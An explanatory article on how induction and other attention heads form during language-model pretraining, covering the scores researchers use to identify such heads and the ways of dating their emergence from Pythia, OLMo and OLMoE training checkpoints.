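# How attention heads become selective during language-model pretraining, and how to date the change from checkpoints

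## Attention heads, induction and training checkpoints

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network, and attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. A mid-sized model has hundreds of them. Every head starts training with random weights and no particular function. By the end, some heads have a function that a person can describe. For example, one head attends, at every word, to the word just before it, while another attends, at a repeated word, to whatever followed that word last time. When in training do heads take on these functions, and does this change explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use what its prompt contains?

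### Prediction, loss and the training clock

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the actual next token had probability $p$, the loss at that position is $-\ln p$, measured in nats. The loss is about 0.69 when $p$ is one half and 2.3 when $p$ is one tenth. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

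Training adjusts the weights in steps, one for each batch of text. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained for research on this process. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a step uses 2,097,152 tokens and the full run of 143,000 steps uses about 300 billion. The team saved 154 copies of each model's weights, called checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps. Anyone can load the checkpoint from step 1,000, run it on any text and inspect its heads just as they would inspect the finished model's.

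Step numbers are not comparable across model families because the number of tokens per step varies. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) includes models with the design of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, trained on only half a million tokens per step. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, gives the token counts for two newer open models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B (the latter routes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks). Step 5,000 falls at 2.5 billion tokens in the GPT-2 reruns, at about 10 billion in Pythia and OLMo 1B, and at 20 billion in OLMoE. Token counts are better for comparing models, but the runs also differ greatly in length. Twenty billion tokens is 7 percent of Pythia's training and 0.4 percent of OLMoE's, so a claim that a head forms "early" is ambiguous without a unit, such as steps,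 tokens or share of training.

### Inside an attention head

At each token position a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. It begins as a code for the token itself. Each layer then adds something to it, and after the last layer the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the standard layer as a sum:

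$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{attention} + \text{MLP}$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, so the word "Dursley" at position 2 can affect a prediction at position 5 only through attention heads. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Pythia 1B has 16 layers of 8 heads, 128 in all.

A head does two separable things, and most of what follows depends on keeping them apart. It determines where to take information from, and it determines what to carry over. The "where" comes from queries and keys. The head multiplies the residual stream at the current position $t$ by one weight matrix to get a query $q_t$, and the stream at each available position $s$ by another to get a key $k_s$. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives:

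$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs only over the current and earlier positions, since the model may not use the text it has to predict. The "what" comes from values and the output matrix. A third matrix $W_V$ extracts a value from each position, the head averages these values using the weights $A_{t,s}$, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ turns the average into an addition to the residual stream at $t$:

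$$\text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V x_s$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this division and drew two consequences from it that matter for induction. First, a head works with vectors of perhaps 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream has hundreds or tens of thousands, so a head can add information at a position without disturbing what is already there. Second, a head's attention weights always sum to one, so it has to attend somewhere even when no position is relevant. In such cases, the induction heads they examined attended to the first token. The value vectors at these default positions tend to be small, so a head can attend heavily to a token and still move almost no information from it.

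### The induction circuit on one sentence

"Dursley" is a good guess for the next word in the unfinished sentence "Mrs Dursley waved and Mrs". A model can predict it even if the name never appeared in its training text. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the model needs two heads in different layers in the simplest case.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous position and writes the identity of the token there into the residual stream.

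| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none |
| 2 | Dursley | "after Mrs" |
| 3 | waved | "after Dursley" |
| 4 | and | "after waved" |
| 5 | Mrs | "after and" |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5 it forms its query from the current token, "Mrs", and its keys from the marks. Only the mark at position 2 matches, so nearly all of the attention goes there. The value comes from the token at that position, "Dursley", and the output matrix uses it to raise the probability of "Dursley" as the next word. Because the marks are shifted by one place, the head attends to the token after the earlier "Mrs". If it compared "Mrs" with the tokens directly, it would attend to the earlier "Mrs" itself and copy the wrong word.

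The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that make no sense. Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model on a string of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a string, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. Repeated random tokens have since become the usual test for such heads.

The same rule also produces characteristic mistakes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared a model's losses on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after its induction heads had formed. Afterward, the model predicted the later pieces of "Dursleys" much better, but its loss rose at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

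*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that an induction head is an ordinary attention head that learned its mechanism during standard training. Real models are more complicated than the example. In the small transformer of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), three previous-token heads fed several induction heads, and each of the three alone could raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Some of the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues trained had a head that attends slightly further back than one token, presumably so that later heads can match longer stretches of text.

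Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour, because tracing the mechanism through the weights is practical in two-layer models without MLPs but much harder in large models. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output raises that token's probability. A head in a large model can pass this test even if no one has established which earlier heads supply its keys or what else it does on ordinary text.

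### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, every head works directly on the token embeddings. The key at position 2 can reflect only "Dursley" and its position, and the query at position 5 can reflect only "Mrs" and its position, so neither contains the information that "Dursley" came right after "Mrs". An earlier layer would have to add that information before the head computes its keys, and a one-layer model has no earlier layer.

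Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer model can instead learn a large table of "skip-trigrams", each of which raises the probability of a particular next token when one token is the current token and another occurred anywhere earlier. Such a model could well learn that after "Mrs" any surname from earlier in the text becomes more likely. Given "Mrs Dursley waved at Mr Potter and Mrs", it would then favour both "Dursley" and "Potter", because it could not tell which had followed "Mrs". It would also depend on having learned in training that these words are surnames, and that knowledge does not help with random tokens.

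Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) support the informal argument with a proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They consider a sequence in which arbitrary bits alternate with markers. One marker is a question mark, the sequence ends with a second question mark, and the correct output is the bit that followed the first. In a one-layer model, the bits reach the final position only through a few sums, and their contribution to those sums is the same wherever the first question mark stands. That contribution must therefore contain enough information to recover any of the bits. This means that the number of heads, times the width of the token codes, times the bits of numerical precision, must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows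 only with the logarithm of the length. An enormous one-layer model could still do induction in principle, but only on texts of limited length.

Olsson and colleagues also tested the explanation by building the missing mechanism into the architecture. They made each key an adjustable blend of the key at its own position and the key at the previous position. With this change, one-layer models also gained the ability to benefit from long contexts, which they had otherwise lacked.

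### Checking a circuit by ablation

The previous-token head and the induction head form a circuit, a set of components that together carry out one behaviour. Attention patterns alone cannot establish that a model relies on such a circuit, partly because a head can attend to a position and move almost no information from it. The standard check is ablation, in which researchers replace a head's output with something uninformative and measure what gets worse.

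The simplest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero, but later layers may never have received a zero there in training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) therefore replace a head's output with its average over many prompts. Removing almost any heads does some harm, so Xu compares the accuracy lost by ablating a candidate circuit with the accuracy lost by ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

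If performance collapses when a circuit is disabled, the circuit is necessary for the behaviour. To test whether it is also sufficient, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues note that circuits rarely pass both tests while staying small, and that a typical one accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour. One reason is redundancy: if three previous-token heads do the same work, ablating one may change very little even though that head contributes to the behaviour.

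### Two meanings of in-context learning

The phrase "in-context learning" became popular with GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They gave the model a prompt containing worked examples of a task, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case to complete, and did not change its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with several. In-context learning in this sense is measured by few-shot accuracy. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a task afresh from the examples or only recognises one it learned in training.

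The other meaning does not involve tasks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a model's loss falls steadily with position in the text, roughly as a power law, because later tokens have more preceding context. During training, the models learned to use short-range information before long-range information. Olsson and colleagues used this falling loss as their definition and measured it as the gap between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. The gap was about 0.4 nats in most of the 2022 models, after rising abruptly early in training, when induction heads appeared. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, at the 500th token as at the 50th.

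Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference can reasonably be seen as related measures of in-context learning, but dating its start by one does not date it by the other. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) argues that any text in which context lowers the loss on what follows involves some in-context learning, with few-shot tasks as one region of a wide range. However, when Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in 12 models, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task shown in the examples. The token-loss difference depended more on induction heads, at least in models above roughly 345 million weights.

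Few-shot accuracy reflects more than one ability. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that define endings for made-up words, show three of the four possible combinations and ask for the fourth. Copying the nearest example therefore gives a different answer from applying the definitions. In OLMo-2-7B checkpoints between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word in the question that names the missing ending began to influence the answer more than the nearest example did. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens.

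## Scoring a head for a named capability

To find out when a head takes on its function, researchers have to test it at many checkpoints. Pythia 1B has 128 heads and 154 checkpoints, which makes almost 20,000 attention patterns to inspect, so researchers instead give each head a score for how well it fits one function. Some scores measure only where the head attends, while others measure how the model's predictions change when researchers alter the head. A head can score high on one kind and low on the other.

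### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues introduced the usual score for induction in 2022. The input is a sequence of $n$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself. In the second copy, the position that an induction head should attend to is always $n-1$ places back, whatever the tokens are. The prefix-matching score is the head's average attention to these target positions:

$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{t=n+1}^{2n-1} A_{t,\,t-n+1}$$

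An example sequence for $n=4$ is "lamp seven grey oak lamp seven grey oak". The table compares invented attention weights for an induction head with the weights of a head that attends equally to every available position.

| Position | Current token | Target | Induction head | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | seven (position 2) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 6 | seven | grey (position 3) | 0.70 | 0.17 |
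| 7 | grey | oak (position 4) | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Average | | | 0.80 | 0.17 |

A perfect previous-token head would score zero here because it attends to positions 4, 5 and 6. A perfect duplicate-token head would also score zero because it attends to the earlier copy of the current token, in positions 1, 2 and 3. The score therefore separates both kinds of head from induction heads, whose targets are only one or two positions away.

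Four tokens are too few in practice, since attention spread evenly across the tokens scores 0.17. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) uses 50, which lowers this score to about 0.014. For models with context windows shorter than 100 tokens, the sequence is shortened to fit. The paper also counts the last token of the second copy, whose target is the first token of that copy, but this can add only about 0.02 to the score. Yin and Steinhardt use the same length and average over 1,000 random sequences, so that a head's reaction to a few particular tokens has little effect on the score.

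### Logit attribution

The prefix-matching score doesn't measure what a head does with the token it attends to. A few heads in models with more than 16 layers attend just as induction heads do, but make the attended token less likely. Olsson and colleagues also introduced logit attribution, which checks whether the head raises the logit of the right token.

As its last step, a model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix $U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score that the model then turns into a probability. Multiplying a single head's output by $U$ gives that head's direct contribution to every logit:

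$$c_t = U \, \text{output}_t$$

Aoyama and colleagues centre these contributions on zero, keep the positive ones, and compare the right token's contribution with those of the other tokens in the test sequence. Suppose that at the second "lamp" a head's centred contributions are 3 for "seven" (the right token), 1 for "grey", and negative for "lamp" and "oak". The right token then receives three quarters of the head's positive contribution.

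Logit attribution covers only the direct path from the head to the final logits, so it leaves out any effect the head has by passing information to later layers. A previous-token head can therefore score close to zero even if induction would fail without it.

Aoyama and colleagues also test the whole model on the same sequences. They measure what they call associative recall in two ways, by how often the model's top prediction is the right token and by the right token's average rank. In a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights, the best prefix-matching score, the best logit attribution and both recall measures changed abruptly at about the same time, though recall accuracy rose slightly later than the rest. The lag is partly due to how the measures are defined, since a right token that climbs from rank 50,257 to rank 2 improves the average rank without raising accuracy. Because prefix matching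 and logit attribution were highly correlated across their models, Aoyama and colleagues rely mainly on prefix matching, which is simpler.

### The selectivity ratio

Prefix matching tests for a single function. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tests each head for six, using a ratio that applies to any target:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target position}}{\text{average attention to other positions}}$$

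The paper gives the denominator as $1/(T-k)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of targets. With 256 tokens and one target, the ratio could then be at most 255. But Xu reports ratios as high as 98 million, so the calculation must use the head's actual attention to other positions.

The input is a batch of 2,000 sequences, each 256 tokens long. Every sequence consists of filler, a random pair of tokens A and B, more filler, and A again. Xu measures attention from the second A, where the right prediction is B.

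| Class | Where the head attends from the second A |
|---|---|
| Induction | The token after the first A |
| Previous-token | The token just before the second A |
| Duplicate-token | The first A |
| First-token | The opening token of the sequence |
| Self | The second A itself |
| Local | The tokens two to five places back, on average |

A head gets a class label if its ratio is at least 30. The threshold for inclusion in a circuit is higher: 50 for the induction circuit and 100 for the previous-token circuit, because previous-token heads have much higher ratios.

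These cut-offs are less strict than they sound. If the baseline is an average over all 255 other positions, a head with 16 percent of its attention on the target has a ratio of 50, and one with 28 percent has a ratio of 100. The ratio exaggerates differences at the top of the scale, where 10,000 corresponds to about 97.5 percent of attention and 98 million to practically all of it. It also depends on sequence length. The same 16 percent would give a ratio of about 25 on a sequence half as long, so a cut-off chosen for one length doesn't apply to another.

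Xu had to evaluate the early Pythia 1B checkpoints in 32-bit arithmetic because some baseline attention values were too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, which made the ratios undefined.

The cut-off of 50 has some experimental support. In Pythia 410M, 11 heads reached it, and ablating all of them reduced accuracy on the synthetic batch from 3.7 percent to zero. Xu then applied the same cut-off to three larger models and compared ablating the heads that reached it with ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers.

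| Model | Heads at 50 or above | Accuracy before | After ablating them | After ablating random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

A cut-off of 50 captures the full effect in OLMoE, but the best value differs in the other two models. In OLMo 1B, two heads with ratios above 100 account for the whole drop in accuracy to 0.05 percent. In Pythia 1B, accuracy reached zero only when Xu lowered the cut-off to 10 and ablated 11 heads.

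The percentages make the comparison look more secure than it is, because the starting accuracies are very low. OLMo 1B gets 20 of the 2,000 sequences right before ablation and one afterward. In OLMoE, removing random heads also destroys most of the ability, and Xu suggests that this is because the same layers contain many other heads involved in induction. In Pythia 1B, a single random draw is a poor control. When Xu repeated the control for the 11-head set, accuracy after removing random heads ranged from 0.65 percent to 36 percent, and Xu found no consistent explanation for the increases.

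Measuring attention at a single position is another weakness. Xu repeated the classification at five positions in a GPT-2-sized model with 124 million weights. Of the heads Xu had labelled, 11 of the 14 "self" heads and 7 of the 9 previous-token heads kept their labels at all five positions. Roughly a fifth of these labels therefore depended on the position measured.

### Why one label per head hides induction heads

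The simplest way to use six ratios is to label each head with the class for which its ratio is highest. This works when heads are spread fairly evenly across the classes. But by the end of training, more than half of the heads in Pythia 1B and about four fifths of those in OLMo 1B are attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text.

A head can have a strong first-token ratio and still do induction. In Pythia 410M, the 15th head of the 12th layer has a first-token ratio of 287 and an induction ratio of 124. Labeling it by its highest ratio makes it a first-token head, so a search for heads labeled "induction" would miss it. Yet ablating it alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction test.

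Xu therefore recommends screening every head for the capability in question, regardless of which class fits the head best. In Pythia 410M, Xu first ranked the heads by participation ratio, a measure of how varied a head's output is, and labelled each of the top 80 with its best-fitting class. Only one was labelled an induction head. Xu then screened all 384 heads and found 11 with an induction ratio of at least 50.

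Ablation indicates that the longer list is better. Removing the six heads ranked highest by participation ratio cut induction accuracy by 43 percent. Removing the heads labelled "induction", along with those whose second-best class was induction, cut it by 77 percent. Only removing all 11 heads from the full screen reduced it to zero.

Best-class labels can therefore make heads appear to lose a capability across a series of checkpoints when they still have it. If a head keeps its induction attention while its attention to the first token grows, its label will eventually change from "induction" to "first-token". The number of heads labelled "induction" would then fall, even though the heads still did induction.

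### A null test with random targets

A ratio of 50 means little unless we know how high the ratio can go by chance. Xu estimates this by keeping the head and the text the same and replacing the induction target with a randomly chosen position. Xu repeats this 500 times and uses the 99th percentile of the resulting ratios as a noise floor.

Xu ran the test on five checkpoints of Pythia 1B to see whether the noise floor moves during training.

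| Step | 99th percentile, random targets | Maximum, random targets | Highest real induction ratio | Heads above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7.33 | 125 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256 | 178 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74 | 192 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 768 | 152 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482 | 182 | 33 |

The 99th percentile stays between 1.45 and 2.08, so a researcher can use the same cut-off at all five checkpoints. The maximum doesn't work as a cut-off because it depends on whether one of the random targets happens to be a position on which some head concentrates its attention. At steps 5,000, 80,000 and 143,000, the maximum is higher than the ratio of the best induction head, so using it would reject every head in the model.

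With 128 heads, a 1 percent error rate would put one or two above the noise floor by chance. Xu counted 20 to 43, so most of these heads attend more to the induction target than to a random position. The null test can't show whether they matter for induction, so Xu uses a ratio of about 2 to select heads for further testing and keeps a ratio of 50 for claims about which heads belong to the circuit.

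### The function-vector score

It is hard to identify what some heads do from where they attend. Function-vector heads, for example, carry a summary of the task and don't have to attend to any particular position. Yin and Steinhardt identify these heads by copying their output from one prompt to another.

Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word. A normal prompt contains ten worked examples, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", followed by a new word, "early". The score takes three steps:

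1. Run the model on many correct prompts for the task and average the head's output. If the head carries a summary of the task, this average should contain it.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt now says "hot: short" and "tall: cold". The words are the same, but the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt twice, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record how much the replacement raises the right answer, "late".

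In symbols, with $\tilde p$ for a shuffled prompt, $y$ for the right answer, $\bar a$ for the head's average output on correct prompts and $f(\cdot)[y]$ for the model's output for $y$:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

If the right answer has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled examples and 0.16 with the replacement, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt average over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task. When they ablate the heads, they compute the scores on 26 of the tasks and measure the damage on the other 11 and on 8 new ones. Otherwise they might select heads that matter only for the tasks used to find them.

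The function-vector score takes more compute than attention scores. One run of the model on a text gives the attention weights of all its heads, but the function-vector score needs a separate run for each head and prompt. For Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, testing 37 tasks with 100 prompts each takes about 3.8 million runs per checkpoint. Unlike attention scores, the function-vector score also depends on later layers. If those layers can't yet use a task summary at an early checkpoint, inserting one will not help, and the head will score close to zero whatever its output contains.

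Yin and Steinhardt define function-vector heads as the 2 percent of heads with the highest function-vector scores, and induction heads as the 2 percent with the highest induction scores. The two groups share no heads in 7 of the 12 models they studied and overlap by 5 to 15 percent in the rest. But the scores are correlated. In most of the models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads. Ablating the top induction heads can therefore also reduce the model's ability to carry task summaries.

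Selecting the top 2 percent of heads works for comparing heads within a finished model. It can't be used to decide whether a kind of head exists yet, because every checkpoint has a top 2 percent, including the one from before training. Dating the change requires a fixed cut-off, such as a stated prefix-matching score or a selectivity ratio of 50.

### When attention and causal effect disagree

Prefix matching and selectivity measure where a head attends. Logit attribution traces a head's output directly to the prediction, but only the function-vector score and ablation involve changing the head and observing the result. In simple induction, attention measures and ablation give similar results for most heads that produce the copied token, but differ for the heads that come before them. Eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B have ratios above 100 for the previous token, but none passes the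 induction screen. Xu found that ablating these eight reduced induction accuracy from 4.05 percent to zero.

More complicated tasks produce the opposite disagreement, in which some heads have the expected attention pattern but no apparent effect. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 described "name-mover" heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to the recipient's name and copy it, and "S-Inhibition" heads, which attend to the giver's name and suppress it. Xu looked for heads with these attention patterns in three models, ablated the top five of each kind, and compared the change in accuracy with the change from ablating ten random sets of heads in the same layers.

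| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the recipient | +7 points | −17 | −18 |
| Random control | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Attend to the giver | −33 points | −32 | +1 |
| Random control | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

Of the three models, Pythia 1B has the head with the sharpest name-mover pattern, which attends about 20 times as much to the recipient as to the giver. Yet removing the model's top five name-mover heads raised performance by 7 points. That gain is only about one standard deviation above the random control, so it is weak evidence that these heads interfere with the task, but much better evidence that the model can do the task without them. In OLMoE, removing heads with the same pattern lowered performance by 18 points, while random removals barely lowered it.

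Xu calls heads such as Pythia's name-mover heads "correlates" because their attention fits the task but removing them does not hurt performance. Other categories include "causes", whose removal hurts performance, and "interferers", whose removal helps. A head's category can depend on what else the researcher removes. When Xu ablated Pythia's name-mover and S-Inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 points when Xu ablated only the S-Inhibition heads. The name-mover heads apparently contribute once the other route to the answer is gone.

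A head's score also depends on which outcome is measured. In OLMoE, ablating the S-Inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the average gap between the logits of the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, so someone measuring only accuracy would conclude that these heads were irrelevant.

### The same heads on ordinary text

All of these tests use narrow inputs, such as random tokens, lists of examples or sentences built from a template. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for examining what a head does across a broad sample of text. A user picks a head, views the passages where it attends most strongly, and can then trace which information at the attending and attended-to positions produced the attention. In the paper's case studies of Claude Haiku 3.5, a head's behaviour on broad text seldom matched what a narrow test had suggested.

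Induction itself is one example. HeadVis has an induction score that works like prefix matching but uses ordinary text. In early layers, heads with high scores mostly copy literally. In middle layers, Luger and colleagues found heads that follow the same rule with looser matches. One matches rhymes: at "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because the vowel sounds match, and then raises the probability of a line break, copying the attended token as an ordinary induction head does. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score misses these looser matches because it counts only exact repetitions of a token.

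Earlier work had found that another head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad range of text, it also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Luger and colleagues then varied the year and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from the examples.

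A score based only on which tokens a head attends to can miss what the head responds to. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at that "a", and the later head responds to places that do not belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

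These four case studies come from one model and were chosen partly because they were instructive, so they can't establish how common such mismatches are. A wider check has since become easier. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the tool was available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

The narrow scores still have some value despite the HeadVis cases. Xu ablated the four OLMoE heads that passed the random-token screen while the model read ordinary web text. At positions where the next token had already occurred, accuracy fell 7.5 times as much as it did after ablating random heads from the same layers. The four heads therefore help with repetition in real text, though they may also do other things there.

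## Dating the change from a series of checkpoints

Scoring the same head at every checkpoint gives a curve, and the head's formation date is a point on that curve. Researchers choose the point in several ways, and the choice can shift the date by billions of tokens. The spacing of the checkpoints also limits precision, because researchers can only place the change somewhere between two checkpoints.

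### Criteria for a date

The simplest criterion is the first crossing of a threshold. Xu dates a head to the first checkpoint at which its selectivity ratio reaches the cut-off for its function, such as 50 for induction. The exact cut-off hardly matters if a head's score rises sharply between two checkpoints, but it matters a lot if the score levels off near the cut-off. In OLMo 1B, one of the three heads in the final induction circuit ends training at a ratio of 56, so it would have no formation date with a cut-off of 60. To date a whole circuit, a researcher also has to decide how many heads must cross. Xu finds three OLMo 1B heads above 50 at 23 billion tokens, but no checkpoint with five. A first crossing also doesn't guarantee that the head keeps its function, since the score may fall again.

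Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise. They fit the prefix-matching curve with straight segments joined end to end and take the first joint as the date. The slope of the next segment measures how fast the head forms. Together, the date and slope distinguish a delayed rise from a slow one, which a threshold date can't do because both reach the threshold late. However, the joint can fall anywhere between two checkpoints, so the date looks more precise than it is. In their training runs, checkpoints above 100 million tokens are 100 million apart, so a fitted date of 150 million rests on scores at 100 and 200 million.

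Another option is the steepest point of the curve. It needs no threshold, but it depends on how the researcher measures training. Suppose a score follows

$$s(t) = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + 9}$$

where $t$ is in billions of tokens. Plotted against $t$, the curve is steepest at 1.7 billion tokens, where the score is 0.25. Plotted against the logarithm of $t$, it is steepest at 3 billion, where the score is 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 gives 3 billion on both plots.

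Researchers can also date a behaviour rather than a head. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give Pythia models a single prompt containing a repeated string and look for the first checkpoint at which the most probable next token is correct. If the finished model gets the answer right, they use binary search, testing a checkpoint near the middle of training, then one near the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests rather than 154. Their estimate is the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it, so a model that fails at step 1,000 and succeeds at step 2,000 gets a date of 1,500.

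Like the recall accuracy that Aoyama and colleagues measured, this criterion tends to give a later date than head scores do. It also applies to the whole model, so it doesn't show which heads changed. To identify them, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint before it. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing probability. The attention patterns and the behaviour therefore changed within the same interval, although the team chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt.

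Binary search works only if a model that has learned the answer keeps giving it. Baherwani and colleagues checked this for their tasks, but it doesn't hold for every measure. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia models on the "Mary and John" sentences, counting how often each model prefers the right name to the wrong one. Pythia 160M starts near 50 percent, falls to 32 percent at step 2,000 and later gets almost every sentence right. A search for the first checkpoint above 50 percent could end up on either side of the dip. Dahiya and Blondin therefore find the lowest point first, then date the recovery to the first later checkpoint above 50 percent.

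### Head L4·H4 in Pythia 1B

The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B is L4·H4 (layer 4, head 4, both counted from zero). Xu scored it at ten checkpoints, and the table below shows six of them. The last column gives a second measure, discussed later.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Induction selectivity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 0.2 | 27.4 |
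| 512 | 1.07 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| 3,000 | 6.29 | 171.8 | 48.1 |
| 10,000 | 20.97 | 150.7 | 35.6 |
| 143,000 | 299.89 | 181.6 | 28.3 |

The ratio crosses 50 between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens. Any cut-off between 4 and 171 gives the same interval, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the lack of checkpoints within that interval.

It is tempting to draw a line between the two measurements and read off where it reaches 50. If both axes are logarithmic, the estimate is

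$$t = 1.07 \times \left(\frac{6.29}{1.07}\right)^{\ln(50/3.9)\,/\,\ln(171.8/3.9)} \approx 3.5 \text{ billion tokens}$$

But there is no particular reason to expect a straight line on those axes, and other axes give quite different answers.

| Token axis | Selectivity axis | Estimated crossing (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Linear | 1.7 |
| Linear | Linear | 2.5 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 3.5 |
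| Linear | Logarithmic | 4.6 |

All four estimates use the same two measurements. They differ because of assumptions about the shape of the curve, so none is better supported than the interval itself.

Scoring L4·H4 at Pythia's public checkpoints for steps 1,000 and 2,000 (2.10 and 4.19 billion tokens) would help date the change, because both lie inside the gap. This would have one of three results, assuming that the head's ratio does not fall back below 50 in between.

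| Ratio at step 1,000 | Ratio at step 2,000 | Crossing (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 50 or more | 1.07 to 2.10 |
| Below 50 | 50 or more | 2.10 to 4.19 |
| Below 50 | Below 50 | 4.19 to 6.29 |

The original interval spans a factor of almost six. Each of the new ones spans a factor of two or less.

In Xu's test with random targets, the best induction head in Pythia 1B had a ratio of 125 at step 1,000, so at least one head had crossed 50 by 2.10 billion tokens. Xu doesn't name this head. If it was L4·H4, the estimate of 3.5 billion tokens for its crossing is much too late. It could also be L5·H7, whose ratio at step 3,000 was 164, almost as high as L4·H4's. Xu's results conflict on when a head first crossed 50. In the head-by-head analysis, no head is above 50 until the checkpoint at 6.29 billion tokens, but in a separate table, one of the three final induction heads is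 above 50 at about 0.5 billion.

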